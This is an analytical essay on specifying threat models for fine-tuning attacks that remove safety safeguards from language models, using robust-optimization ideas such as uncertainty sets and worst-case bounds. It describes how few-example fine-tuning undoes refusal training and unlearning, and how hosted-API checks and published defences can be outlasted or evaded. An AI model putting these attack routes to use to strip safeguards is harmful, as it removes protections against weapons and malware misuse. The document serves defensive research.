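# Specifying the threat model for fine-tuning attacks on model safeguards

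## What does it mean to say that a safeguard resists fine-tuning?

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard in an AI model survives changes to the model. Developers train safeguards into large language models to prevent misuse. For example, a model may refuse a request for help with a weapon, or lack the knowledge needed to answer it. A common way to weaken a safeguard is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. People often fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, such as matching a house style or sorting legal documents, but the same process with other examples can produce a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

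Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who present the testing toolkit *TamperBench*, report that researchers have proposed dozens of defences. They complain that the papers proposing these defences differ in their attacks, threat models and measures of success. A model may resist fine-tuning for a hundred training updates but fail by the thousandth, or resist under one choice of settings but fail under another. The claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a set of attacks. That set might contain every weight change below a certain size, every training run below a certain length, or any training at all.

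### What fine-tuning does to a model

A language model turns text into a prediction of the text that follows, and its weights, a list of billions of numbers, determine which prediction it makes. Write $\theta$ for the whole list. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a given set of examples. If the examples pair harmful requests with answers that fulfil them, a low loss means that the model gives those answers high probability. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ has one entry per weight: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. A gradient step moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction,

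$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, scales the length of the move. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples, and an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) may rescale the gradient weight by weight. Fine-tuning is this same loop, started from weights that a developer has already trained.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs much less. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and adds to it the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, where $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. A small rank $r$ keeps the number of trained entries low. A square matrix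 12,288 entries wide, the size in OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while at rank 2 the two thin matrices together have 49,152. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough for such a matrix. On GPT-3, their method cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file that stores the result of one fine-tuning run from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, the user adds $BA$ to $W_0$, which gives a model with the same structure as the original.

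LoRA lowers an attacker's costs without restricting the attacker, who can choose any rank or switch to full fine-tuning. Even at low rank, a LoRA run may move the weights far from their starting values, because a rank-one matrix can have entries of any size.

### Refusal, unlearning and filtering

Refusal training comes after a model's main training. It teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. Unlearning also comes after the main training, but it aims to remove that knowledge. In data filtering, the developer removes dangerous documents from the training data before training begins, so the model never learns from them.

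Refusal training proved very easy to undo. A Stanford HAI policy brief (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten training examples at a cost of under 20 US cents. The model then complied with requests for bomb-making instructions and malware, although the researchers had trained it on neither. They concluded that fine-tuning had broadly removed the guardrails on existing behaviours rather than adding new ones. Stanford HAI also reports that fine-tuning on benign, widely used datasets weakened the safeguards to some extent, so a customer could weaken them by accident.

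Unlearning has done little better. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and found that adversarial fine-tuning consistently undid the best refusal training and unlearning methods within dozens of updates. Papers that introduce a special defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but Casper and colleagues report that the best defences last several hundred updates when other researchers attack them. The comparison is rough because one update usually uses several examples. Ten thousand examples in batches of eight, for instance, make 1,250 updates. A gap still remains, as one would expect if the defenders tested against the attacks they had in mind.

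Results for filtering are mixed but more encouraging overall. Casper and colleagues judge that filtering out a whole scientific domain can build a more durable safeguard, while filtering for simple tendencies such as toxicity, or for narrow scientific topics, does not. One attempt at filtering for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective. A model that has not learned about biological threats can still answer questions about them when a user pastes the relevant textbook or paper into the prompt. Resistance to fine-tuning does not prevent this, which is one reason to state exactly which routes a claim covers.

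### Who controls the training

In a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the provider runs the training. The customer can use the resulting model but never holds its weights. The provider therefore sees the data, sets the limits on training and can inspect the finished model. Microsoft checks the training data, fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and evaluates the finished model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. (The guide also sets the minimum upload at ten examples, as many as the Stanford group needed.) A provider can also moderate the model's answers during use or mix safety examples into the training, both of which are listed in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*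 (2025).

None of this makes a hosted service safe. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) demonstrates attacks that a provider cannot detect by checking items one at a time, and concludes that such checks alone cannot protect the service. The provider can also, for example, look for patterns across a whole upload or close the service. OpenAI is closing its own. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

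The holder of open weights, meaning trained parameters that anyone can download and change, faces no such provider. Hossain and colleagues sort defences by whether they act before release, during the user's fine-tuning, or afterwards as a repair. Only defences that act before release are available here, because the others require a central party to control the training. Users can also delete any filter that the developer ships with the model, and the developer cannot take the model back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an April update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company reverted to the earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month. Altered models also circulate openly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load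 of models*, reported that in July 2026 the platform Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *A Few Steps Further* that the two sides also act in a fixed order. The defender commits to one set of weights and publishes it. The attacker then examines those weights and chooses the data, optimizer, learning rate and length of training in response. Because the attacker picks a training budget after the defensive training has ended, a developer can't rely on longer defensive training to counter longer attacks.

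### The parts of a threat model

A threat model writes these assumptions down. It has six parts.

- **Goal.** A malicious attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still good enough to be of use. A careless customer has no such goal, and a safeguard that survives careless fine-tuning has passed a much easier test.
- **Access.** The attacker may hold the weights, or only an upload form.
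- **Knowledge.** With open weights, the prudent assumption is that the attacker knows how the defence works. A developer who assumes less should state it.
- **Permitted actions.** These include which weights the attacker may train, with what data, loss and optimizer, and whether the attacker may alter the model by means other than training.
- **Budget.** One can count updates, examples, computing time or money, and the choice of unit matters.
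- **Success.** Someone has to fix a level of harmfulness that counts as a broken safeguard, and a level of remaining ability below which the attack has failed.

People tend to overlook the condition that the model must stay capable after the attack. Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if harmful compliance rises and the model keeps most of its general capability. They allow a loss of at most 10 per cent, relative to the original model, on a standard exam of knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped this condition, their search for the most harmful settings found models that scored as very harmful but had lost much of the ability that would make them dangerous. Even with the condition in place, each of the 21 open-weight models they tested had at least one attack that raised its harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 10 per cent limit is a judgement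 call. Raising it to 20 per cent increases the measured harm, so two testers with different limits can reach different verdicts on the same model.

With the parts fixed, the developer's problem takes a compact form:

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta}\ \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}}\ H\big(A(\theta)\big).$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of weights the developer would be willing to release, which excludes useless models. The attack family $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attack procedures the claim covers, and $A(\theta)$ is the weights after attack $A$. $H$ measures harm. To match the definition of success above, let $H$ equal the harmfulness score if the attacked model has kept its abilities and zero otherwise. The inner maximum is the harm from the most damaging attack on a given release, and the outer minimum is the lowest that worst-case harm can be when the developer chooses which weights in $\Theta$ to release.

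The minimum is on the outside because the developer must choose the weights before seeing the attack. If the developer could choose them afterward, the minimum would go on the inside, and the resulting harm would be the same or lower. Testing against a single attack replaces the maximum with one of its terms, so it gives a lower bound on the worst harm, but the developer needs an upper bound. Adding attacks to $\mathcal{A}$ can raise the maximum but never lower it. The worst-case harm therefore depends on which attacks $\mathcal{A}$ includes. Robust optimization, the mathematics of decisions that must hold against a set of disturbances, studies how to choose such sets, which are called uncertainty sets.

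### Hitting time and two kinds of guarantee

Instead of fixing the attacker's budget and asking about harm, one can fix the harm and ask how long the attacker takes to reach it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, make this precise. They first specify an attack protocol: the weights it trains, the optimizer, the rule for step sizes and any random sampling of examples. The hitting time of that attack is then

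$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \inf\{\,t \ge 0 : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\},$$

the first update at which the expected loss on the attacker's examples falls to a threshold $\epsilon$. If the loss never gets there, the hitting time is infinite.

A guarantee is a lower bound on this number. Rosati and colleagues call it a certificate, and require that the developer can compute it from some property of the released weights and that it holds for every release and attack dataset in a stated class. An attack-relative guarantee covers one specified attack. A robust guarantee covers every attack in a family, so it cannot exceed the hitting time of the fastest:

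$$B \le \inf_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A).$$

A bound of one update is worthless, because an attack that has not already succeeded at release needs at least one.

A model with a single weight shows how much an attack-relative guarantee can differ from a robust one. Suppose the developer releases $a = 0$, the attacker's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, and success means a loss of 0.01 or less. Plain gradient descent then takes 19 updates at a learning rate of 0.1, 3 updates at 0.5 and 1 update at 1. "At least 19 updates" is a true attack-relative guarantee for the first of these attacks. For the same released model, the best robust guarantee against all three attacks is one update, which amounts to no guarantee.

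If every attack in a family stops after at most $T$ updates, and an attack counts as harmful when it reaches the threshold, then the worst case in the min-max formula is harmless exactly when the fastest hitting time in the family is greater than $T$.

Low loss on the attacker's examples is a proxy for harm, since a model can fit those examples and still answer new requests badly. The definition can include a condition on retained ability, but a tester has to add it. The count of updates also starts only when training does, so it excludes any earlier preparation. An attacker might first rewrite the weights so that the model's outputs stay the same but training goes faster, and Rosati and colleagues would count that work separately. The amount of computation per update also varies, because an update may process eight examples or eight thousand.

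### What fifteen defences assume about the attacker

Published defences rarely come with a guarantee of either kind, but one can infer their assumptions about the attacker from the losses their designers use in training. Zloczower and colleagues did this in a survey of fifteen methods, twelve of them published since 2025, and found two broad strategies. Twelve of the fifteen methods try to stop harmful training from making progress, which the survey calls anchoring. The other three are self-destructing defences, which let harmful training proceed but try to make it ruin the model's general ability, so that the attacker ends up with a harmful but useless model. The survey also finds four templates for the training loss, which cut across the two strategies.

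| What the defence is built around | What the developer does | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded perturbation | Trains the model to stay safe under the worst small disturbance of its activations or weights | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| The representations present at release | Strips useful structure from the model's internal activations on harmful text | RepNoise, KT-IPA (in part) |
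| A short simulated attack | Runs a brief attack during training and penalizes its result | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA (in part) |
| A trained link between harmful and benign behaviour | Arranges for progress on harmful data to damage ordinary performance | SEAM, SDD |

The sorting is not always clean. AntiDote appears under bounded perturbations in the survey's own table, while the text treats it as a simulated attack, and LoX involves no training against disturbances at all: it strengthens the main directions in which safety training had already moved the weights. But the templates themselves are clear enough. In the first, the developer minimizes

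$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_{c}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones well, $L_c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks alone, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that second term. This is the developer's min-max problem in miniature, with a set $\Delta$ of small disturbances in place of the attack family. SAM-unlearning disturbs the weights. Vaccine disturbs the internal activations, so even perfect success on its training problem would not directly bound how far an attacker has to move the weights.

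Look-ahead defences, which make up the third row, use a different loss:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta).$$

The developer simulates an attack on the current weights, producing $\theta'$, and applies a penalty $R$ to the result. Booster simulates one harmful step and penalizes the resulting fall in harmful loss. MLAC and TAR simulate several steps. CTRAP also simulates one step, but its penalty trains the attacked model to produce a fixed error token on ordinary dialogue, which makes it a self-destructing defence that uses look-ahead.

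RepNoise, from the second row, pushes the activations that harmful text produces toward random noise, which is meant to leave later training little to build on. The methods in the last row do not simulate an attack. SEAM trains the model so that its gradients for harmful and ordinary tasks oppose each other, and a step that lowers the loss on harmful tasks raises it on ordinary ones. SDD trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, and relies on the attacker damaging the model's ability to follow instructions while undoing that training.

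Zloczower and colleagues conclude that every template protects against a finite description of the attacker, and that nothing enforces the protection once the weights are released. The form of the loss shows that the developer didn't train for protection beyond the region or horizon written into it, but it doesn't prove that protection fails there. A model trained against one simulated step might withstand ten thousand, and only experiments can show how far the protection extends. Zloczower and colleagues continued the attack on six of the fifteen defences, and harmfulness ended higher than at release in every run.

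Two of the templates suggest a natural limit for the attack family. Bounded perturbations suggest a limit on distance, under which $\mathcal{A}$ contains every change that leaves the weights within some radius $\rho$ of the released ones (a norm ball). Simulated attacks suggest a step budget, under which $\mathcal{A}$ contains every training run of at most $T$ updates. The other two templates suggest no limit, so a developer who relies on RepNoise or SEAM must either take one from whatever tests have been run or claim resistance to any amount of training.

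A member of the public would probably take "resists fine-tuning" to mean that last claim, which sets no limit at all. Taken literally, it is unachievable. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at best make the work onerous. It is far from settled how onerous the work would be. Casper and colleagues note that even when a model withstands thousands of updates, the attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they leave open whether the attacker would have any real trouble getting the training data.

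## How does robust optimization choose what to guard against?

No developer can guard against unlimited training, so a tamper-resistance claim needs a limit on the attacks it covers. People who plan factories, bridges and share portfolios have to set a similar limit. They commit to a plan before they know the yields, forces or prices it will meet, and a plan that copes with everything imaginable is often too expensive or impossible. Robust optimization grew out of such problems and offers several well-studied ways to set the limit.

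### A constraint that must hold in every case

A linear program chooses a list of quantities $x$ to minimize a cost, subject to constraints such as $a^\top x \le b$. The coefficients $a$ are data, and in practice the planner rarely knows them exactly. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, give the example of a chemical plant that splits raw materials into components and recombines them. The plant can't use more of a component than the splitting stage produced, however poor the raw material was. They therefore ask that the constraint hold for every value of the data in a chosen uncertainty set $U$:

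$$a^\top x \le b \quad \text{for all } a \in U, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \max_{a \in U} a^\top x \le b.$$

This is a robust constraint. It involves no probabilities, and inside $U$ it holds without exception.

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 problems from NETLIB, a standard test collection, and found that slight changes to the data could make the supposedly optimal solution badly violate the constraints. Robust solutions avoided this, and the researchers were surprised to find that these solutions were still nearly optimal.

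Robustness can also be impossible. In another of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's examples, the planner picks two non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and must satisfy

$$a x_1 + x_2 \ge 1, \qquad x_1 + (2-a)x_2 \ge 1,$$

where $a$ lies somewhere between ½ and 1½. Anyone who knows $a$ can solve this: choose $(1,0)$ if $a$ is at least 1, and $(0,1)$ otherwise. A planner who has to choose first is stuck, because $a = ½$ forces $x_1$ to be zero and $a = 1½$ forces $x_2$ to be zero. A developer who publishes weights is in the second planner's position. There may be a release that withstands each attack without there being any release that withstands them all.

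### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

Suppose a lorry has to carry 100 crates. Each weighs 10 kilograms, give or take 1 kilogram, and the planner must decide how much capacity to pay for. The nominal load is 1,000 kilograms.

The oldest uncertainty set is the box, which A. L. Soyster introduced in 1973. Each coefficient can take any value in its range, independently of the others. In the worst case, every crate is 1 kilogram overweight, so the lorry needs a capacity of 1,100 kilograms. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call this approach extremely conservative, since coefficients seldom all reach their worst values at once.

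Their alternative is an ellipsoid. They had set out its theory more generally in *Robust Convex Optimization* (1998). If crate $j$ weighs $10 + z_j$ kilograms, the ellipsoid contains every combination with $\sum_j z_j^2 \le \theta^2$, where the planner chooses $\theta$ based on how much risk is acceptable. The largest total deviation in this set is $\theta\sqrt{100}$, which occurs when all 100 crates are overweight by the same amount. At $\theta = 3$ the lorry needs 1,030 kilograms of capacity. For a general linear constraint, the safety margin is $\theta\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2 x_j^2}$, where $\sigma_j$ is the half-width of the range of coefficient $j$. Existing algorithms solve the resulting problem about as efficiently as a linear program.

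However, this ellipsoid doesn't match the weights the crates can have. It includes the impossible case of a single crate being 3 kilograms overweight and excludes the possible case of 100 crates each being 1 kilogram overweight.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a third set in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The planner fixes a budget $\Gamma$ and guards against every case in which at most $\Gamma$ coefficients move to their worst values and the rest don't change. A coefficient that moves partway counts as a fraction. The lorry then needs $1{,}000 + \Gamma$ kilograms. A budget of zero ignores uncertainty, and a budget of 100 gives Soyster's box. The robust problem remains a linear program for every budget.

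The price of robustness is whatever the planner gives up for the extra protection. Here it is capacity:

| Budget $\Gamma$ | Capacity needed | Bound on the chance of overload, if deviations are independent and symmetric | Overload if someone makes every crate 1 kg too heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 kg | 100% | 100 kg |
| 10 | 1,010 kg | 61% | 90 kg |
| 20 | 1,020 kg | 14% | 80 kg |
| 30 | 1,030 kg | 1.1% | 70 kg |
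| 40 | 1,040 kg | 0.03% | 60 kg |
| 100 | 1,100 kg | 0% | none |

With a budget of 30, the planner adds 3 per cent more capacity instead of 10, and random variation will overload the lorry at most about once in ninety trips. But an adversary who packs the crates will overload it on every trip.

### Why the bargain fails against an adversary

The third column of the table comes from the bound $\exp(-\Gamma^2/2n)$, with $n = 100$ coefficients. At $\Gamma = 30$ this is $\exp(-30^2/200)$, or about 1.1 per cent. Its derivation shows exactly where randomness enters. Let $Z$ be the sum of the deviations $z_j$. For any positive number $s$,

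$$P(Z > \Gamma) \;\le\; e^{-s\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{sZ}\big] \;=\; e^{-s\Gamma}\prod_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{sz_j}\big] \;\le\; e^{-s\Gamma + ns^2/2}.$$

Setting $s = \Gamma/n$ minimizes the right-hand side and gives the bound. The first inequality holds for any random quantity. The equality requires the deviations to be independent, so that the average of the product equals the product of the averages. The last inequality requires each deviation to be symmetric around zero and no larger than 1. Under these conditions, heavy and light crates mostly cancel, and a typical total deviation is at most 10 kilograms. If each crate is exactly 1 kilogram over or under with equal probability, the true chance of overload at a budget of 30 is below the bound, at about 0.09 per cent.

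An adversary can defeat the bound while keeping the distribution of each crate's weight symmetric. Suppose the adversary tosses one coin per trip and makes all the crates heavy on heads and all of them light on tails. An inspector who weighed only one crate per trip would see nothing odd, since it would be overweight half the time and underweight half the time. Yet the lorry would be overloaded on half its trips. If the adversary skipped the coin and always made the crates heavy, the lorry would be overloaded on every trip.

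The gap widens as the number of coefficients grows. Holding the bound at 1.1 per cent takes a budget of $3\sqrt{n}$, so with a billion coefficients the planner need only guard against about 95,000 of them moving, fewer than one in ten thousand. Language models have billions of weights but are not linear constraints, so the figure does not transfer directly. It is still a reason to be wary of testing safeguards with random noise. Training pushes the weights in a coordinated direction, so protection that relies on changes cancelling out may do little against it.

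Ben-Tal and Nemirovski use their ellipsoid to calculate a safety margin, and they say explicitly that it does not approximate the set of possible outcomes. In their example, each coefficient always lands at one end of its range or the other, and $\theta$ is set to 6, which brings the chance of a violation below one in ten million. With more than 36 coefficients, that ellipsoid contains none of the possible outcomes. The margin is still sufficient because the coefficients are independent.

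Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's portfolio example shows how an adversary can reverse the ranking of two plans. An investor divides money among 150 shares with expected profits of roughly 15 to 20 per cent, where the more profitable shares are also riskier. With $\theta = 1.5$, the robust plan divides the money equally among all the shares. In 3,600 simulated years, it always made at least 11 per cent. Guarding against the whole box would mean putting everything into the safest share, a plan Ben-Tal and Nemirovski dismiss as too conservative to be of interest. But if an adversary set all the returns within the same ranges, the diversified portfolio would lose about 2 per cent, while the safest share would still earn almost 13 per cent.

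Budget sets and ellipsoids can still be useful against adversaries. If the adversary packing the crates has only thirty 1-kilogram weights to hide, a capacity of 1,030 kilograms is enough on every trip. But the planner then needs evidence of how many weights the adversary has, which calculations that assume the crates vary independently can't provide.

### Sets built from data

Planners with good records can use them to choose the set $U$. In *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2013) do this with hypothesis tests, which reject a proposed probability distribution if it is inconsistent with the data. They collect all the distributions that the test does not reject, which very probably include the true one. They then build $U$ so that a decision which satisfies the constraint everywhere in $U$ also satisfies it with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ under each of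 those distributions. Because the data rule out many possibilities, the resulting sets are much smaller than traditional ones with a similar guarantee, and the plans are less cautious.

Tulabandhula and Rudin (2013), in *Robust Optimization Using Machine Learning for Uncertainty Sets*, let the uncertainty set vary with circumstances. For example, an ice cream parlour in Boston should not stock up for peak summer demand in winter, so its uncertainty set for sales should depend on the weather. One of their methods trains a model to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles of sales from the day's conditions and uses the range between them as $U$. A more cautious version uses every model that fits the past data nearly as well as the best one and merges their ranges. If the models come from a sufficiently simple class, statistical learning theory gives an upper bound on how often new outcomes will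 fall outside the set.

Distributionally robust optimization puts the uncertainty in the distribution itself. The planner minimizes expected cost under the worst distribution in some neighbourhood of the data:

$$\min_{x}\ \sup_{P\,:\,\Delta(P,\hat P)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_P[f(x,z)].$$

Here $f$ is the loss, $\hat P$ gives equal probability to each past observation, and $\Delta$ measures the distance between distributions. A popular choice is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The distributions within distance $r$ of $\hat P$ form a Wasserstein ball. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) showed that under mild conditions the problem reduces to a finite convex program, and often to a linear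 one.

How large should $r$ be? Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, quote a theorem for independent samples from a distribution in which extreme values are rare. For a radius of at most 1, the chance that the true distribution lies outside the ball is no more than

$$c_1\exp\!\big(-c_2\,S\,r^{\max\{N,2\}}\big),$$

where $S$ is the number of samples, $N$ is the number of uncertain quantities, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that do not depend on $S$ or $r$. With ten uncertain quantities, halving the radius at the same level of confidence takes about a thousand times as many samples. Long and colleagues add that the constants are hard to estimate and the bound is loose, so in practice people choose $r$ by checking candidate values on data they have held back.

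All three methods make a similar assumption, that future data will come from the same source as past data. Bertsimas and colleagues assume that past observations are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and their guarantee covers a future draw from that distribution. Tulabandhula and Rudin assume the same of pairs of circumstances and outcomes, and their more cautious version also needs a known limit on the error of the best available model. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) describes Wasserstein balls as protection against sampling error, the chance difference between a finite sample and its source.

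Attacks on safeguards do not arrive this way. Attackers copy methods that worked and drop those that failed, and the release of a new defence gives them a reason to try something that isn't in the records. A developer who fitted an uncertainty set to last year's attacks would have no statistical guarantee about next year's, however many attacks the records held. (Careless customers are another matter. A company that fine-tunes a model on its legal documents does not choose those documents to defeat a safeguard, so a large sample of ordinary fine-tuning jobs could say something useful about future ones, at least until customers' habits change.)

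Once the planner has fixed $r$, the worst-case cost over the Wasserstein ball is an upper bound on the cost under every distribution in the ball, even one that an adversary picked. Only the argument that $r$ is large enough depends on independent samples. Similarly, the lorry's guarantee against thirty hidden weights holds as long as there are no more than thirty.

### What happens outside the set

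Ordinary robust optimization gives no guarantee for data outside $U$. Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, trace this to earlier work's tacit assumption that the planner is responsible for the consequences when, and only when, the data fall inside the set. They find this assumption unreasonable in many applications. For example, a communication network that handled traffic during an exceptional event as promptly as on an ordinary day would cost too much to build, but the network still should not lose all the extra traffic.

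Their remedy, the globalized robust counterpart (they called it comprehensive at the time), treats $U$ as the normal range of the data and limits how quickly things may get worse beyond it:

$$\text{violation of the constraint at } z \;\le\; \alpha \cdot \mathrm{dist}(z, U) \quad \text{for every physically possible } z.$$

Inside $U$ the distance is zero, so the constraint must hold exactly. Outside $U$, the violation can be at most $\alpha$ times the distance, where the planner sets $\alpha$. An extremely large $\alpha$ gives the ordinary robust constraint.

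If the lorry's normal range is the budget set with $\Gamma = 30$ and distance is measured in total kilograms, the case in which all the crates are overweight lies 70 kilograms outside the set. A capacity of 1,030 permits an overload of 70 in that case, so $\alpha$ is 1. Setting $\alpha = ½$ requires a capacity of 1,065, and $\alpha = 0$ requires the full 1,100. The planner can thus increase protection against extreme cases gradually by lowering $\alpha$.

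Long and colleagues dispense with the set. In robust satisficing the planner names a target cost $\tau$, somewhat worse than the best cost on past data, and looks for the decision with the smallest $k$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f(x,z)] - \tau \;\le\; k\,\Delta(P,\hat P) \quad \text{for every distribution } P.$$

The number $k$ measures fragility, or how fast the expected cost can overshoot the target as reality departs from the data. Long and colleagues argue that a manager will find it easier to name an acceptable cost than a radius in a space of distributions. They stress that their method is not a looser form of robust optimization, because it limits the overshoot far from the data, where a robust solution has no limit. In exchange, it tolerates some overshoot near the data, where a robust solution would allow none.

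One of their examples shows that guarding against a small set can leave a firm as exposed to large demand as having no plan. The firm must stock ten locations before it knows the demand, and each may need up to 100 units. Stock costs 1 per unit if ordered in advance and 2 per unit as an emergency order later. If the firm guards against any pattern of demand that totals 400 or less, the optimal robust plan is to order nothing in advance. Wherever the firm puts its stock, the worst case in the set places the demand elsewhere, so advance stock looks like a waste. If every location then needs 100 units, the firm pays 2,000 for emergency orders, when advance stock would have cost 1,000. Robust satisficing always orders something in advance here, as long as the target is above zero and no higher than 1,000.

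It is unclear how far such a rule could apply to a safeguard. A model's behaviour can change abruptly during training, whereas a lorry's overload grows linearly. Some violations also can't usefully be treated as partial, because a model that gives a complete recipe for a nerve agent to one request in ten has failed. But a developer can at least ask how harmful the model becomes after twice as much training as the defence was built to withstand.

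### When the set depends on the decision

So far, the planner's choice has not affected what might go wrong. *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Nohadani and Sharma, 2016) studies problems where it does, replacing $U$ with a set $U(x)$ that changes with the decision. In its example, a planner chooses a route across a road network where delays can lengthen some roads by up to half, with a limit on the total delay. The shortest route without delays has length 95, but 127 in the worst case. An ordinary robust planner takes a route of length 97.4 whose worst case is about 110. If the planner can also pay to make one road more predictable, a third route becomes best, with length 95.3 and a worst case of about 108.

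*A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems* (Lefebvre, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) considers two forms of dependence with opposite effects. In one, the planner pays to shrink the range of a particular coefficient, as with the road. In the other, the overall budget of uncertainty is $b + w^\top x$ with non-negative weights $w$, so a plan that uses more components is exposed to more uncertainty. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) applies the idea to sets of distributions.

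These problems are harder to solve. Nohadani and Sharma proved that even a linear problem with a flat-sided set becomes NP-complete once the set may shift in proportion to the decision. No polynomial-time method is known for NP-complete problems, whereas the same problem with a fixed set is easy. Lefebvre and colleagues use an equivalence between these problems and bilevel optimization, in which a leader moves first and anticipates a follower's best reply. When a developer releases model weights, the follower is a real person rather than a mathematical stand-in for bad luck, as it is in a road network.

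A developer does not necessarily need a decision-dependent set when the attacker can see the defence. The min-max problem already lets the attacker respond to the released weights, so the attack family can stay the same for every defence if it contains every training run an attacker could carry out. A fixed family becomes inadequate when the developer narrows it to known attacks or to those that seem likely. Which attacks are likely depends on the defence, and a list compiled from attacks on earlier models omits any that someone designs later after reading how the new defence works. A developer who wants a short list therefore has to let it change with the defence and add attacks made specifically for it. The computational results suggest that finding the worst of these will be hard.

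### Four tests for a set of attacks

A good uncertainty set covers what may happen, sacrifices little performance, keeps the optimization problem solvable, and leaves the planner with a tolerable outcome if something outside the set occurs. The same criteria apply when the uncertainty is about attackers, though some of the evidence usually used to judge them doesn't apply.

Coverage changes the most when the uncertainty comes from an attacker. For crates or share prices, a planner can justify an uncertainty set by showing that the true outcome will probably violate no constraint, even if the set contains none of the possible outcomes. Against an attacker, the set has to contain the attacks, and the planner has to justify it by what attackers can do and afford, such as how much computing they can buy or how many suitable examples they can find.

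Robustness requires more conservative choices, which for a model developer mean higher training costs and some loss of ordinary ability. It makes sense to work out what full protection would require before arguing about probabilities. The lorry planner needed only 7 per cent more capacity for complete protection than for the budget of 30, and making the solutions to the NETLIB problems robust barely worsened them. Protection against unlimited fine-tuning would require a much larger sacrifice. A developer who demands protection against too large a family of attacks may find, like the planner with two conflicting constraints, that no release qualifies.

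Tractability means that the worst case can be computed, or at least bounded from above. For a linear constraint and an ellipsoid, a single formula gives the worst case. For a language model, the worst case is the outcome of the most damaging training run in the family, and testers can only search for it. This makes it tempting to choose a family for its convenient mathematics. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski list several reasons for using ellipsoids and call the neat form of the resulting problem the most important. That reason is fair when the disturbance is random and a probability bound covers the cases outside the ellipsoid, but it gives little reason to expect an attacker to stay inside a ball around the released weights.

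Behaviour outside the set matters more with an attacker than with a natural hazard such as a storm, because an attacker can adapt to a published limit. An attacker who reads that a safeguard holds for 1,000 updates can plan for 2,000, so the developer should expect attacks just beyond the stated limit.

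## Is a limit on how far the weights move the right limit?

A norm ball limits the attacker to changes $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \rho$, where the norm is usually Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A Euclidean ball is the simplest ellipsoid, so it shares the convenient mathematics of ellipsoids. Several published defences train against the worst change in such a ball, around either the weights or the model's internal activations.

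### Training against the worst point in a ball

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write the problem for unlearning as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

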